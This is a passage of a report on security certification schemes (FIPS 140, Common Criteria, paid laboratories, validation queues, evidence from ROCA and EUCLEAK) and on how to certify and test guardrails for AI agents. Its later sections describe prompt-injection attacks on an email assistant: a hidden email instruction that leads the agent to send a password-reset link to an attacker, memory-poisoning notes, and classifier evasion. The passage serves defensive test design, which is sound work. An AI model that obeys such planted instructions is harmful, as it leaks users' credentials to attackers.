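Defenders of paid laboratories can point out that the PIN entry device skipped the government review. Laboratories inside the official schemes face much closer supervision. *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) sets out the American rules for laboratories that test cryptographic modules. NVLAP is NIST's programme for accrediting laboratories.

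Before accreditation, the laboratory's staff sit an exam and government assessors visit, typically for two or three days. The laboratory must then find faults that the government has deliberately built into a test product. Its staff may not test any module they helped design, program or document. An independent laboratory is not allowed to have any financial interest in the work beyond its fees.

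After a laboratory is accredited, government reviewers give it penalty points for problems they find in its reports, and NIST's *Cryptographic and Security Testing LAP* requires it to stay below 12 points over two years. NVLAP can suspend or revoke the laboratory's accreditation if its reports are deficient. The points partly address Anderson and Fuloria's complaint about licences, because a government can impose a small penalty without discrediting all of the laboratory's past work.

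These safeguards are better at catching incompetence than leniency. Reviewers read the laboratory's report but don't handle the module, so they are unlikely to notice an attack that the laboratory never tried. The test with built-in faults shows what staff can find when they know the government is watching, but not how hard they look when a customer is paying. A laboratory must also submit at least two reports a year to stay accredited, so it could lose its accreditation if it became so strict that vendors avoided it.

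European smartcards are the best example of supervision that worked. Vendors chose and paid the laboratories there too, but representatives of the EU countries' intelligence agencies sat on a committee called SOG-IS. *Assurance and Sustainability* credits this "informal cartel" with keeping evaluations honest for a while, until companies and countries undermined it by gaming the system. Anderson gives no figures, but the praise carries some weight because the paper is scathing about Common Criteria in general. The case suggests that evaluation can be strict even when vendors pay for it, as long as the supervisors are expert and willing to enforce their standards.

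### When the vendor runs the test itself

For cryptographic algorithm testing, NIST lets a vendor use its own accredited laboratory instead of an outside one and send the results to the CAVP. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025* (2025) calls this a first-party laboratory. It belongs to the company that makes the product or to the same corporate group, for example through ownership of more than half the shares, but it must be organisationally independent.

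This sounds like the most extreme conflict of interest possible, but the laboratory has very little to decide. It asks NIST's server for a test, and the server generates the inputs. The laboratory runs them through the company's software and returns the outputs, which the server checks against the right answers. The CAVP then issues the certificate. Moore and colleagues surround this process with further rules:

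| What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Developers test their own work | The tester, the laboratory manager and the person who signs the report must all be independent of development |
| The laboratory picks easy inputs or marks generously | NIST's server generates the inputs and checks the outputs |
| The laboratory tests something other than the product | It must record the exact hardware and software and be able to reproduce the results on a current version |
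| Someone outside the laboratory submits results | Only laboratory staff may use the access key that NIST issues |
| Nobody can investigate later | The laboratory must keep its test records for at least five years |

The laboratory must also complete a practice validation of each algorithm on a demonstration server before it may test that algorithm for a real certificate, according to NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS*. Accreditation, including an on-site audit, takes roughly two to four months.

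NIST's server receives only the outputs, so NIST can't tell which software produced them. A dishonest company could run NIST's inputs through someone else's correct code and submit the outputs as its own. The rules on records and reproducible results make this riskier for the company, because an auditor can ask the laboratory to repeat the test.

NIST limits first-party laboratories to algorithm tests, so a vendor still needs an outside laboratory to test the complete module or its source of randomness. Those tests require someone to interpret documents and judge whether the evidence is good enough, which a server can't do.

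The Boeing 737 Max shows the danger of letting a company make such judgements about its own product. In Anderson's account, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing's engineers take over much of the safety evaluation and certification from its own staff. The aircraft's new flight-control software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing's safety analysis did not anticipate that the software might activate when it shouldn't. Two crashes killed 346 people. As part of the remedy, the regulator resumed checking each new plane itself.

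Guardrail tests could follow the same division. A vendor might safely run the tests of a gate that blocks email to unknown addresses if an outside server generated the test cases and checked both the decisions and the records. But the result of a search for new prompt injections depends on how hard the tester tries, so a vendor's staff could try three obvious wordings, find nothing, and truthfully report that no attack succeeded.

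### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Almost all the evidence about paid evaluators comes from individual cases, so it can't show how evaluators would have behaved under another arrangement. The strongest experimental evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions.

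Under this ordinary system, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For the plants in the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one, and paid them from a central pool, so they no longer depended on pleasing the plant. The researchers also had someone else repeat some of the auditors' measurements, a process called back-checking. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how accurate the back-checks showed their reports to be.

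The auditors began to report more truthfully, and far fewer plants received false reports of compliance. The plants then reduced their pollution. This last result matters most because it shows that better auditing can change how companies behave as well as what auditors write. It also fits the economic argument that cleaning up becomes more attractive once a company can't get a clean report by choosing the right auditor.

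The auditors in the experiment misreported emissions even though anyone with the right instrument can measure them. An exact test therefore protects against a biased tester only if somebody else checks the result, as NIST's server does for cryptographic algorithms.

The researchers in Gujarat made several changes at once, so we can't tell from the main results how much each one contributed. Product certification also differs from pollution auditing. Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable, but security laboratories specialise, and one that knows firewalls might be useless for smartcards or guardrails. A scheme could still draw at random from the laboratories qualified for each kind of product, provided there were enough of them.

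Back-checks would also be harder for guardrails than for chimneys. If two teams measure the same chimney under the same conditions and get very different results, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. But two honest laboratories can attack the same guardrail for a week and find different weaknesses, so a missed attack doesn't prove that a laboratory was lax. A scheme could instead extend NIST's test with built-in faults by sending laboratories guardrails with known weaknesses, disguised as ordinary commercial work, where leniency is most likely.

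The measurements reported in Gujarat also bunched just below the limit, a useful warning sign because honest measurements would not be expected to do so. A certificate that shows only "pass" hides this kind of pattern. If a guardrail standard required products to stop 95% of attacks, and laboratories had to publish the exact percentages, a scheme could check whether suspiciously many products scored 95% or 96%.

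The hardest part to copy may be that a factory can't easily move to another state to find a friendlier auditor. A Common Criteria vendor can choose among 18 countries that issue certificates, so if only one of them assigned laboratories at random, a vendor that wanted an easy evaluation could apply in another.

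## How far do certificates lag behind the products they describe?

Even an honest, well-supervised laboratory cannot keep a certificate up to date. The vendor may wait a year or more for the certificate. Once it has one, every security patch creates a new version that nobody has certified. The standard also ages, and replacing it can take most of a decade. Earlier products with an Orange Book rating also lagged well behind the market.

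FIPS 140 offers the best public record of these delays, because NIST publishes the name and status of nearly every module under review.

### The queue for a FIPS 140-3 certificate

The CMVP was slow to start issuing certificates under FIPS 140-3. It began reviewing modules against the new version in 2022 and had finished only 19 when it announced emergency measures in February 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by the certification consultancy Corsec. Corsec also cites monitoring figures that show the wait for the government's part of the process growing from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 days the following May. Modules still being validated under FIPS 140-2 took a little over a year.

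On 21 February 2024 the CMVP proposed "provisional validation" for modules that laboratories had submitted before January 2024. It later renamed this interim validation and planned to start processing requests in June. An interim certificate would last two years instead of the usual five, and the vendor could extend it by submitting more paperwork. Corsec warned that agencies might not accept interim certificates when buying products.

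These measures did not shorten the wait much, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a talk from the testing laboratory Lightship Security. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people ran the programme. Testing took two to four months, but a simple software module then spent 13 to 15 months in the queue. In October 2025 the CMVP began shorter, more focused reviews of some modules, including the simplest software. It aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of that year and to clear it by mid-2026.

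NIST's lists show how far it got. The September 2025 figure below comes from Lawlor. The July and August lists are archived in *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) by sec-certs, a research project that preserves certification records. NIST published the latest list on 24 November. NIST withholds the names of a few modules, so the counts in the last column are minimums.

| Date of NIST's list | Modules in process | Waiting for a reviewer (at least) |
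|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | No figure |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 | 37 |
| 10 August 2026 | 217 | 19 |
| 24 November 2026 | 182 | 12 |

The CMVP missed its target for mid-2026, but the queue for a reviewer shrank quickly after that. By late November, most of the delay was outside that queue. Of the 174 modules that NIST named, 72 were in review, 50 were waiting for a laboratory to answer the reviewers' comments, and 15 were waiting for a new submission. Eight of the 12 modules without a reviewer had reached that stage within the previous four weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been at that stage since 2025. NIST assigns a reviewer only after the laboratory has paid a fee, so these four may not have been waiting for NIST.

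Individual modules also suggest that the process has sped up. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* follows an Intel network module that joined the list in June 2025. It waited 250 days for a reviewer, and the review and comments then took about three months. A wireless module from the lock maker Allegion was still at the fee stage on 24 July 2026, but reviewers had sent comments to its laboratory by 16 October.

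Two modules are too few to establish an average, and published estimates still disagree. The Linux supplier CIQ tells customers in *FIPS Certification Status* that NIST's review typically takes at least 12 months. Most modules that finished review in 2025 and 2026 did take that long, but one that a laboratory submits now may take less time.

### Seven years to replace a standard

NIST published FIPS 140-3 in 2019, but certificates under its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, moved to the historical list only on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). The older modules kept working, but NIST tells agencies they "should not include" historical modules in new purchases, according to Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*. The change therefore affects sales before it affects running systems. It is too early to say how many purchases it has delayed.

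The certificates for versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9 of OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many other products contain, ended that day. From then until November, the only OpenSSL version with an active certificate was 3.1.2, which has none of the new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

OpenSSL released post-quantum algorithms in version 3.5 in April 2025. It announced that October that the module had been submitted to the CMVP (OpenSSL, 2025), and the certificate arrived in November 2026. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) puts the gap between release and certificate at about 19 months. About 13 of those months came after the submission.

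Meanwhile, ordinary web browsers had begun using post-quantum key agreement. Organisations that must use validated cryptography were therefore behind the general public in adopting a protection that the US government wanted them to have. In December 2026 Hurst found 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3, of which only 23 covered ML-KEM or its counterpart for signatures, ML-DSA. Eight software certificates covered ML-DSA, and six of them dated from November.

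A certificate for the library does not immediately help someone who bought a finished product. If the manufacturer built OpenSSL into its own program, the customer has to wait for a new build, because updating the separate copy of OpenSSL on their computer does not change the program. The manufacturer also has to check that the laboratory tested the module on the operating system the product uses. Adding a tested system to the certificate takes another submission to the CMVP. For example, the CMVP certified wolfSSL's encryption module in July 2024 and approved the first update to that certificate, which added 25 operating environments, in May 2025.

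Common Criteria changes slowly too. In October 2026 Patel described it as still in the middle of its move to the edition of 2022.

### Install the patch or keep the certificate

When a vendor fixes a flaw in a certified product, customers must either install the patch and leave the certified version, or keep the certified version and run code with a known flaw. Patel notes that certified products in use end up divided between the two.

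OpenSSL 3.1.2 received its certificate almost ten months after a flaw in it became public. OpenSSL (2024) announced in January that it had submitted the module, and warned that it would probably be months before a reviewer was free. On 16 May 2024, while the module was waiting, OpenSSL disclosed that checking an extremely large public key could take a very long time, so an attacker who sent such a key might stall the program that received it. OpenSSL fixed the flaw in version 3.1.6, but the CMVP still certified 3.1.2 on 11 March 2025, according to sec-certs' *OpenSSL FIPS Provider*.

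Reviewers were examining the module the laboratory had tested, and replacing it would have meant more testing and more delay. *CGA-crhv-mvc2-v59p*, a notice from Chainguard, which supplies secured software packages, rates the flaw as medium and says that "there is no FIPS certified build available" with the fix.

Users of 3.1.2 can avoid this flaw by rejecting oversized keys before checking them. Another flaw is harder to avoid. The time the module takes to create an ECDSA signature, a common type of digital signature, leaks information about the calculation. The workaround in OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* is to avoid creating these signatures where an attacker could be running in the same data centre. On a public cloud, anyone can rent a machine in the same data centre, so a careful customer would have to stop using the certified module for these signatures.

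The same page shows that such cases are fairly rare. It lists 69 OpenSSL vulnerabilities published after the release of 3.1.2. Only six were inside the cryptographic module, and one of those affected only a later version. Customers could fix the other 63 without changing the certified code, because the module works with newer releases of the surrounding library.

A narrow boundary therefore makes patching much easier. Vendors can freely update the code outside it because no laboratory has examined that code, but the lack of examination is also a drawback, as the SanDisk drive showed.

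OpenSSL promises in its support policy to assess how every new vulnerability affects each certified module until the certificate expires, which for 3.1.2 is March 2030. But it decides case by case whether to ask the CMVP to add a repaired version to the certificate. Public support for the 3.1 series has ended, so OpenSSL distributes repaired versions of that module only to customers of its support service. Someone who uses the free library can still have a valid certificate in 2029 without access to the fixes.

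OpenSSL did better with its next module. It submitted version 3.5.4, but the certificate covers 3.5.9, which includes fixes for two module flaws that became public during the review. The certified version was still out of date within weeks. On 17 November 2026, CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, warned in *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026) that attackers could remotely disrupt software using any 3.5 release before 3.5.10. Most OpenSSL flaws lie outside the module, so the ones in this warning may not affect it.

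### Why FedRAMP prefers patched modules

FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, lets cloud providers either stay on the validated version of a cryptographic module or follow the module's "update stream", which includes patches that the CMVP has not yet validated. When no version is both validated and free of known flaws, FedRAMP generally prefers the patched one. It reasons that a known flaw can be a greater risk than the loss of validation.

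The policy soon changed what vendors offer. Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes cryptographic modules for Java and C#, announced an update stream in August 2025 so that customers could install fixes as soon as they were ready. It understood the policy to allow this as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same. But providers can't postpone validation forever. SafeLogic's *FedRAMP 20x makes cryptography compliance process easier* quotes a requirement that updated major versions go to the CMVP within six months of release.

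FedRAMP kept update streams in the rules it launched in June 2026. A note added in October to FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) excludes new algorithms because nobody has validated them. A cloud provider could therefore use the policy to repair an old module, but not to add ML-KEM to it.

FedRAMP's policy is a sensible compromise for cryptography, because a patch usually changes a small amount of code and the vendor can rerun thousands of known-answer tests before releasing it. But FedRAMP has to trust the vendor to run them. The policy also covers only cloud services, so it doesn't help an agency that wants to patch a certified firewall in its own building.

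### Can a scheme certify a product that keeps changing?

Common Criteria updates certificates through a procedure called assurance continuity. The vendor describes its changes and how they affect security. If the scheme agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. Major changes go back to a laboratory. Patel objects that this process is too slow to keep up with patches, which vendors must release quickly in response to exploits. Repeating the full evaluation for each release is unrealistic because one evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

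EUCC, the European Union's version of Common Criteria certification, was created by a 2024 regulation that lets a vendor have its patching procedure evaluated together with the product. The vendor can then use that procedure to release certain kinds of patch, including fixes for critical flaws, without first needing a new evaluation. That should help with urgent repairs to a product that otherwise stays the same. But Patel notes that the newer mechanisms still tie the certificate to a named version, so they don't suit a product that changes every week.

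NIST is trying to speed up its reviews by automating them. Its server already generates and marks the algorithm tests, and NIST now wants laboratories to submit their evidence about whole modules in a form that software can check. In October 2025 Lawlor described this as a pilot that was not yet fully operational. Automation could save a lot of time, because modules had been spending far longer in the queue than in testing, but it would help less with the parts that need judgement.

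Patel considers two ideas that are more radical. A scheme could certify the process a vendor uses to build and test its software, then examine occasional samples. Or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest of the product change. OpenSSL has in effect done the second, and its vulnerability list suggests this can work when most changes fall outside the core. Patel thinks either would give up part of what a certificate now means, and that no scheme has a workable version of either yet.

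Cloud services are harder still because the vendor runs a single version for everyone and updates it continuously, so customers have no copy of their own to keep in the evaluated configuration.

### How soon would a guardrail certificate go out of date?

The models that run agents change faster than encryption libraries do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. By October it had results for a successor, Mythos 5.1.

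Suppose a laboratory submits a guardrail together with the agent's model, and the certificate takes 13 months, as it did for OpenSSL 3.5. Dividing 13 months by the time between model releases gives the number of newer models that customers could be using when the certificate arrives:

| New model released every | After a 13-month validation | After a 6-month validation | After a 1-month validation |
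|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 newer models | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

The first column of results is close to a worst case, because most of OpenSSL's 13 months went on review, and a guardrail scheme would not have to copy that process. It could automate many of its tests and repeat them often, as the private standard AIUC-1 does with quarterly retesting. Even with quarterly tests, a customer who changes models at a random moment would wait an average of six weeks for the next one.

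A new model is also only one of the changes that could make a guardrail's result out of date. The email assistant shows what might go wrong and which tests a laboratory would need to repeat:

| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | The new model follows hidden instructions that the old one ignored | Attacks, false positives and task completion |
| The prompt | The operator deletes a standing instruction to treat email as untrusted | Attacks, because more of them may now reach the guardrail |
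| A tool | The mail tool gains a "bcc" field that the guardrail doesn't inspect | Exact tests of that tool, and attacks that use it |
| The policy | An administrator exempts a supplier's whole domain from user approval | Exact tests of the new rule, and attacks from that domain |
| The guardrail's classifier | The vendor retrains it on last month's attacks | All the statistical tests, including false positives |

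The results of known-answer tests on a gate that blocks email to unknown addresses would still be valid after a change of model, but a measured attack success rate for the whole assistant would not.

The patch dilemma is also worse for a classifier than for OpenSSL. If someone publishes a wording that gets past the guardrail, anyone can copy it into an email. A customer who keeps the certified version is then open to an attack that requires no skill, and the only workaround may be to turn off the assistant's ability to send mail.

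Installing an untested fix is also riskier for a classifier than for a cryptographic module. When OpenSSL corrects a length check, the module should still give the same answers to every valid input, and the vendor can confirm this on thousands of examples. Retraining a classifier can change its verdict on any email, including those unrelated to the new attack. The repaired guardrail might start blocking real invoices or miss an attack it used to catch. FedRAMP's policy could carry over fairly easily to a gate, but a scheme for classifiers would have to require vendors to repeat the statistical tests before each release, on messages they had not used for training.

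Many customers would not be able to stay on the certified version, because a vendor that hosts the guardrail can replace the classifier for everyone overnight.

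## Have certified products proved more secure?

A certificate that is narrow, out of date and paid for by the vendor could still be useful if certified products were more secure than others. To test this, a researcher could take 200 similar firewalls, send a randomly chosen half through certification, and then have the same attackers spend the same amount of time trying to break into each one. The Gujarat experiment did something like this for pollution audits, but there appears to be no equivalent for security certification.

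Counts of known flaws don't, on their own, show whether certified products are more secure. A certified operating system may have hundreds of recorded flaws and an uncertified thermostat none, because the operating system contains far more code and researchers study it constantly. Even within one type of product, a finding that 7% of certified firewalls have a known flaw is only informative alongside the figure for uncertified firewalls. That figure is hard to calculate because governments publish lists of certified firewalls, but there is no matching list of uncertified ones.

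### What the public record shows

The most thorough study of the record, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), covers every certificate on the official Common Criteria portal, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived. Its software downloaded 10,712 certification reports, security targets and maintenance updates, converted them to text, and searched them for details such as version numbers and references to other certificates.

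The software then looked up each product in the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws with standard descriptions of the products they affect. It accepted a match only if the vendor and main version number were the same and the product names were similar enough. A flaw recorded for version 5.1 would therefore count against a certified version 5.1.2.

Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand. They judged 89% of the matches correct, and 81 of the certificates had no wrong matches. This check measures how often the software matched a certificate to the wrong product, but not how many flawed products it missed. The software found a database entry for only 684 certificates, or 13%.

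About 7% of the certificates (88 active and 274 archived) matched at least one recorded vulnerability. This is a minimum, because most products had no entry that could match. Among the 684 products that had one, the share was 53%, but that may be too high, since a product can get an entry because someone has reported a flaw in it. The records don't support a narrower range than 7% to 53%.

A low count of reported vulnerabilities can be misleading. Smartcards make up about a third of all certificates, but the researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities for them. The smartcard industry does not use the database as its main place to report flaws, so the researchers left smartcards out of the rest of their statistics.

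About 41% of the matched vulnerabilities were public before the product's certification date, even though laboratories are supposed to search for known weaknesses. Some of these flaws may have been outside the evaluation boundary, or the vendor may have fixed them in the certified version. Public documents rarely list the patches a product includes. There is little doubt that one product was certified with known flaws, because a maintenance update three years later fixed three that had been public before certification.

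The most common weaknesses were writing past the end of a buffer, failing to check input and exposing sensitive information. Open-source software had much the same mix, so certification does not seem to change which kinds of mistakes programmers make. This comparison does not measure whether certification changes how many they make.

### Do stricter evaluations go with fewer flaws?

The researchers had no uncertified group, so they compared products that had undergone more and less strict evaluations. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that products evaluated more strictly tended to have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities during their certificates' lifetimes.

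| Stricter requirement for | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (no clear relationship) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Tracking of versions and components | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06 (no benefit found) | 0.14 (no benefit found) |

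Products with higher assurance levels had about as many recorded vulnerabilities as the others, but less severe ones. The correlation between assurance level and severity was −0.28, so assurance level accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. That is too little to call the relationship strong, as Janovsky and colleagues do.

This correlation is what we would expect if deeper evaluation removes the worst flaws. We could also see it if evaluation did nothing, as long as vendors that choose high levels were more careful to begin with or had simpler products. The last row of the table may partly reflect reporting, since the database records reported flaws, and vendors with good procedures for fixing flaws may also be the ones that publish them.

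The researchers caution that their software counts flaws anywhere in the product, even those outside the evaluation boundary. They think this is what customers expect, and they cite a network camera whose certification report assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network. They also caution that many flaws never reach the database and that the certification documents are often ambiguous.

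### How one chip can affect a hundred certificates

Certified products often contain other certified products. In a passport, for example, an application may run on a microcontroller that has its own certificate and cryptographic library. The application's evaluators check that it uses the chip as instructed but don't evaluate the chip again.

In *Chain of trust* (2024), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues mapped 2,712 references among 5,394 certified products. They labelled 400 by hand and trained software to classify the rest, with an error rate of about 10%. They found that 62% of smartcards reused a certified component, compared with less than 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. In November 2023, 23% of valid smartcards depended on ten chips.

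Reusing certified components saves money, lets specialists examine each layer separately and makes flaws easier to trace, but it also spreads flaws. The researchers examined 15 groups of connected products and estimated that a critical flaw in a group's most widely used component would, on average, reach about 70% of that group. An Infineon chip had the most dependants of any component, with 77 other certified products relying on it, and its library contained the flaw known as ROCA.

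### Four flaws that evaluators missed

Researchers have found serious flaws in chips with some of the highest certificates available. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reported a flaw in how an Infineon library generated RSA keys, which let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) reported that the time an STMicroelectronics security chip took to create signatures revealed its signing key. *Minerva* (Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues) found the same kind of leak in a smartcard chip, affecting the Athena IDProtect card. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that electromagnetic signals from Infineon chips revealed how long steps in a signing calculation took, and therefore the key.

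The table counts each certificate as one evaluation. The last column gives certificates that refer to an affected product. Some of those products may not use the faulty function.

| Flaw | Certificates held | How long it went unnoticed | Evaluations that missed it | Certificates that may have inherited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Common Criteria EAL5+, FIPS 140-2 | At least 5 years | At least 16 | 119 |
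| TPM-Fail | Common Criteria EAL4+, FIPS 140-2 level 2 | Up to 17 months after a 2018 certificate | 6 | Not counted |
| Minerva | Common Criteria EAL4+, FIPS 140-2 | About 7 years after the card's 2012 certificate | At least 1 | 32 |
| EUCLEAK | Common Criteria, up to EAL6+ | 14 years | About 80 | Not counted |

The 80 evaluations amounted to far fewer than 80 fresh attempts to find the flaw. Roche lists 77 certifications and 27 maintenance reviews of Infineon chips between 2010 and 2024, but many were repeat evaluations of the same chip, and one chip appears seven times. The same laboratory usually handles the repeats because the evidence is confidential. Similarly, running one attack scenario 80 times covers less than running 80 different scenarios. Roche carried out the full attack on two products and inferred that the other chips shared the weakness. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied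 this, but it developed a fix.

EUCLEAK was also hard to find. The work spanned two years, with long pauses, and required about €10,000 of equipment and physical access to the chip. But Roche worked without the source code, which the evaluators had. Most of these evaluations also included the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis, which requires evaluators to assume a highly capable attacker.

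ROCA reflects worse on the evaluations because a laboratory could have done the analysis that exposed it. The researchers discovered it by statistically analyzing a large number of keys from smartcards, without taking a chip apart or studying its code. By October 2017 they had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and they thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

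Bernstein and others had already given a warning by breaking 184 keys from government-issued smartcards that the manufacturer advertised as certified. They argued that anyone could see from the cards' output that the random-number generators fell far short of the standards.

TPM-Fail reflects poorly on certification because the chip's protection profile explicitly required resistance to timing attacks. Such attacks were therefore within the certificate's scope, unlike the floppy drive on Windows NT. The researchers recovered a key in about 80 minutes by measuring signing times from the computer that contained the chip.

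Their experiment also comes closer than most to a fair comparison, because they ran the same timing tests on security modules from four manufacturers. They recovered keys from the certified STMicroelectronics chip and from Intel's version, which runs as firmware instead of on a dedicated chip. The attack needed about 40,000 signatures from the STMicroelectronics chip and about 1,250 from Intel's version. They found no exploitable leak in the chips from Infineon and Nuvoton. Four manufacturers are too few to show whether certification made the difference, but the same method would work with a larger sample.

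The Minerva fault probably arose from the way one certified product used another. The card used a cryptographic library that had its own certificate. The library's security target described a secure set of functions, which was protected against this kind of leak, and a fast set, which was not. The researchers think the card's developers used the fast set by mistake. The library's evaluators had documented the limitation correctly, but the card still passed its own evaluation. In Böck's *Elliptic curve implementations vulnerable to Minerva timing attack*, the researchers explain that FIPS 140-2 had no requirement about such leaks.

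These cases show that a high assurance level doesn't guarantee security. They don't show how often certified chips fail, because researchers choose famous and widely used targets, and failed attacks rarely get publicity.

### What evaluators catch before sale

The benefits of evaluation are harder to see than its failures. If a laboratory finds a flaw, the vendor fixes it before sale and the public never hears of it. If the laboratory misses the flaw, researchers may announce it at a conference. The public record is therefore biased against certification, and schemes make this worse by keeping the technical reports secret.

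Vendors publish revised security targets, and the revision histories sometimes mention changes made during the evaluation. Patel found one history in which the vendor removed requirements and, in a later revision, added components to the evaluation. These notes show that somebody challenged the original claims, but they seldom show whether the product had a dangerous flaw.

Patel also describes what evaluators find when they test products. One device is supposed to reject outdated versions of a security protocol but accepts one without warning. Another is supposed to check every link in a chain of digital certificates but accepts a chain with an invalid link, which could let an attacker impersonate a trusted server. These are real security flaws, and the prescribed tests are good at finding them because they test each claim separately.

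Searching for known weaknesses is similarly useful, despite its limits. Attackers look for the same outdated libraries and easily found flaws, so removing them before sale should prevent some attacks, though Patel gives no numbers.

Certification may also improve products before they reach the laboratory. Janovsky and colleagues note that, to meet the requirements, vendors may add safeguards that uncertified versions of the same product lack. EUCLEAK offers a small example. Infineon's chips disguised the secret number during the vulnerable calculation, but the disguise was too short, and the fix was to lengthen it. Without the disguise, the attack would presumably have been easier. Roche still advises people to keep using affected security keys, because signing in with one is safer than signing in without one.

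The case for certification is therefore strongest for ordinary flaws. Evaluation plausibly raises the minimum standard of a product class, since every product must pass the same tests and some fail at first. The evidence that it stops skilled attackers is much weaker. Schemes could easily measure how much evaluation raises the minimum standard, because their laboratories know what they made vendors fix.

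### What guardrail schemes should publish

A new guardrail scheme could collect this evidence from the start by keeping a copy of every version submitted and running the same new attacks against all of them a year later. Suppose 60 of 100 guardrails pass certification and 40 fail. If serious attacks later get past 12 of the 60 that passed (20%) and 20 of the 40 that failed (50%), the certificate would have helped buyers choose more secure guardrails. If the rate is about 30% in both groups, the certificate had no predictive value.

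The products that failed serve as a control group, which the older schemes never had. This works only if the scheme records first attempts, because vendors will repair their guardrails and apply again. Comparing the repaired version with the original would also show how much the evaluation improved the product. Guardrails suit this test better than chips do, since a laboratory can run many of them against the same emails at little cost. If a guardrail runs on the vendor's own servers, the scheme would need the vendor to agree to keep the old version available.

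Tests can't replace a record of real incidents, because attackers may use methods that testers haven't thought of. For each incident, the scheme should publish the guardrail's version, the agent's model and whether the attack fell within the certificate's scope. It also needs an estimate of how many customers use each product, because otherwise a popular guardrail with ten incidents would look worse than an obscure one with two.

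The older schemes publish too little about what happens to certificates after they are issued. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, but the public record did not show whether the scheme had withdrawn them or had planned for them to expire early. Some maintenance updates listed known vulnerabilities as out of scope, but the reasons were in an unpublished report. The researchers recommend publishing those reports and explaining why any certificate ends early.

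ROCA shows why an incident report should also name the faulty component. On 20 June 2017, a report about the flaw went to all EU member states. It named two affected smartcard products and the company that assembled them, but not the maker of the chip. Estonia's identity cards used the same faulty library on a different certified chip, and the Estonian government did not learn they were affected until early September, shortly before elections with online voting.

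The same thing could happen with guardrails, because several vendors may build their products on one freely available classifier. If an attacker finds a wording that the classifier misses, all of those products may miss it too. A public list naming the classifier in each certified guardrail would let customers check within minutes whether an incident with another vendor's guardrail affects them.

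Vendors may refuse to apply if a failure would be published under their name. A scheme could start by publishing only totals, such as how many guardrails failed each requirement and how many certified products later had an incident. Buyers could then judge how far to trust the certificate without knowing which companies had failed.

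## How does the AMTSO guideline test products that protect agents?

The anti-virus industry, whose leading testers penalised Qihoo and Tencent in 2015, has written guidance on testing guardrails. The guidance comes from AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose members include security vendors and the laboratories that test their products. According to AMTSO's *Documents*, it has published testing advice since it was founded in 2008, and it adopted this guideline on 2 September 2026.

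A new working group wrote the guideline "at speed" over a few months (AMTSO newsletter, 2026) and took public comments until 20 July. The details below come from the June draft, AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), so the adopted text may differ.

The guideline covers any product that claims to protect an AI agent, whether it runs inside the agent, on the user's computer or in the cloud. Two products that protect the user equally well should get the same score, even if one removes the hidden instruction from the stranger's email and the other blocks the outgoing message. To judge how well a product protects the user, the tester has to follow the attack from start to finish. Each step can look innocent by itself, because the email assistant opens messages, searches the mailbox and writes to new addresses every day.

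### Running a single attack

To test whether a guardrail stops the hidden instruction in the invoice email, a tester would give the email assistant a fake mailbox containing a fake password-reset link, and set up a mail server to receive anything sent to the attacker's address. AMTSO wants testers to record whatever might affect the outcome, including the model's version and sampling settings, the assistant's tools and permissions, and the guardrail's configuration.

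The tester first runs the assistant without the guardrail. The assistant should be able to complete an ordinary task, such as answering a genuine question about an invoice. The attack should also succeed, with the reset link arriving at the tester's server. If the attack can't succeed even without protection, the tester may not count it as one that the guardrail missed. Anti-virus testers have long had the same problem with malware samples that no longer work. An attack on an agent can stop working because a server is down or because a model update makes the assistant ignore the instruction.

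The tester then turns the guardrail on and repeats the attack. Before each new run, the tester normally resets the conversation, the assistant's memory, the mailbox and the attacker's server. Without a reset, the first run might leave the attacker's address among the assistant's known contacts, which could make the second attack easier.

Some attacks depend on what stays in the assistant's memory. One email might persuade the assistant to save a note that the attacker is a trusted supplier, and another might exploit that note a week later. To test such an attack, the tester keeps the memory between the two emails, checks that the assistant saved the note and later acted on it, and reports what carried over.

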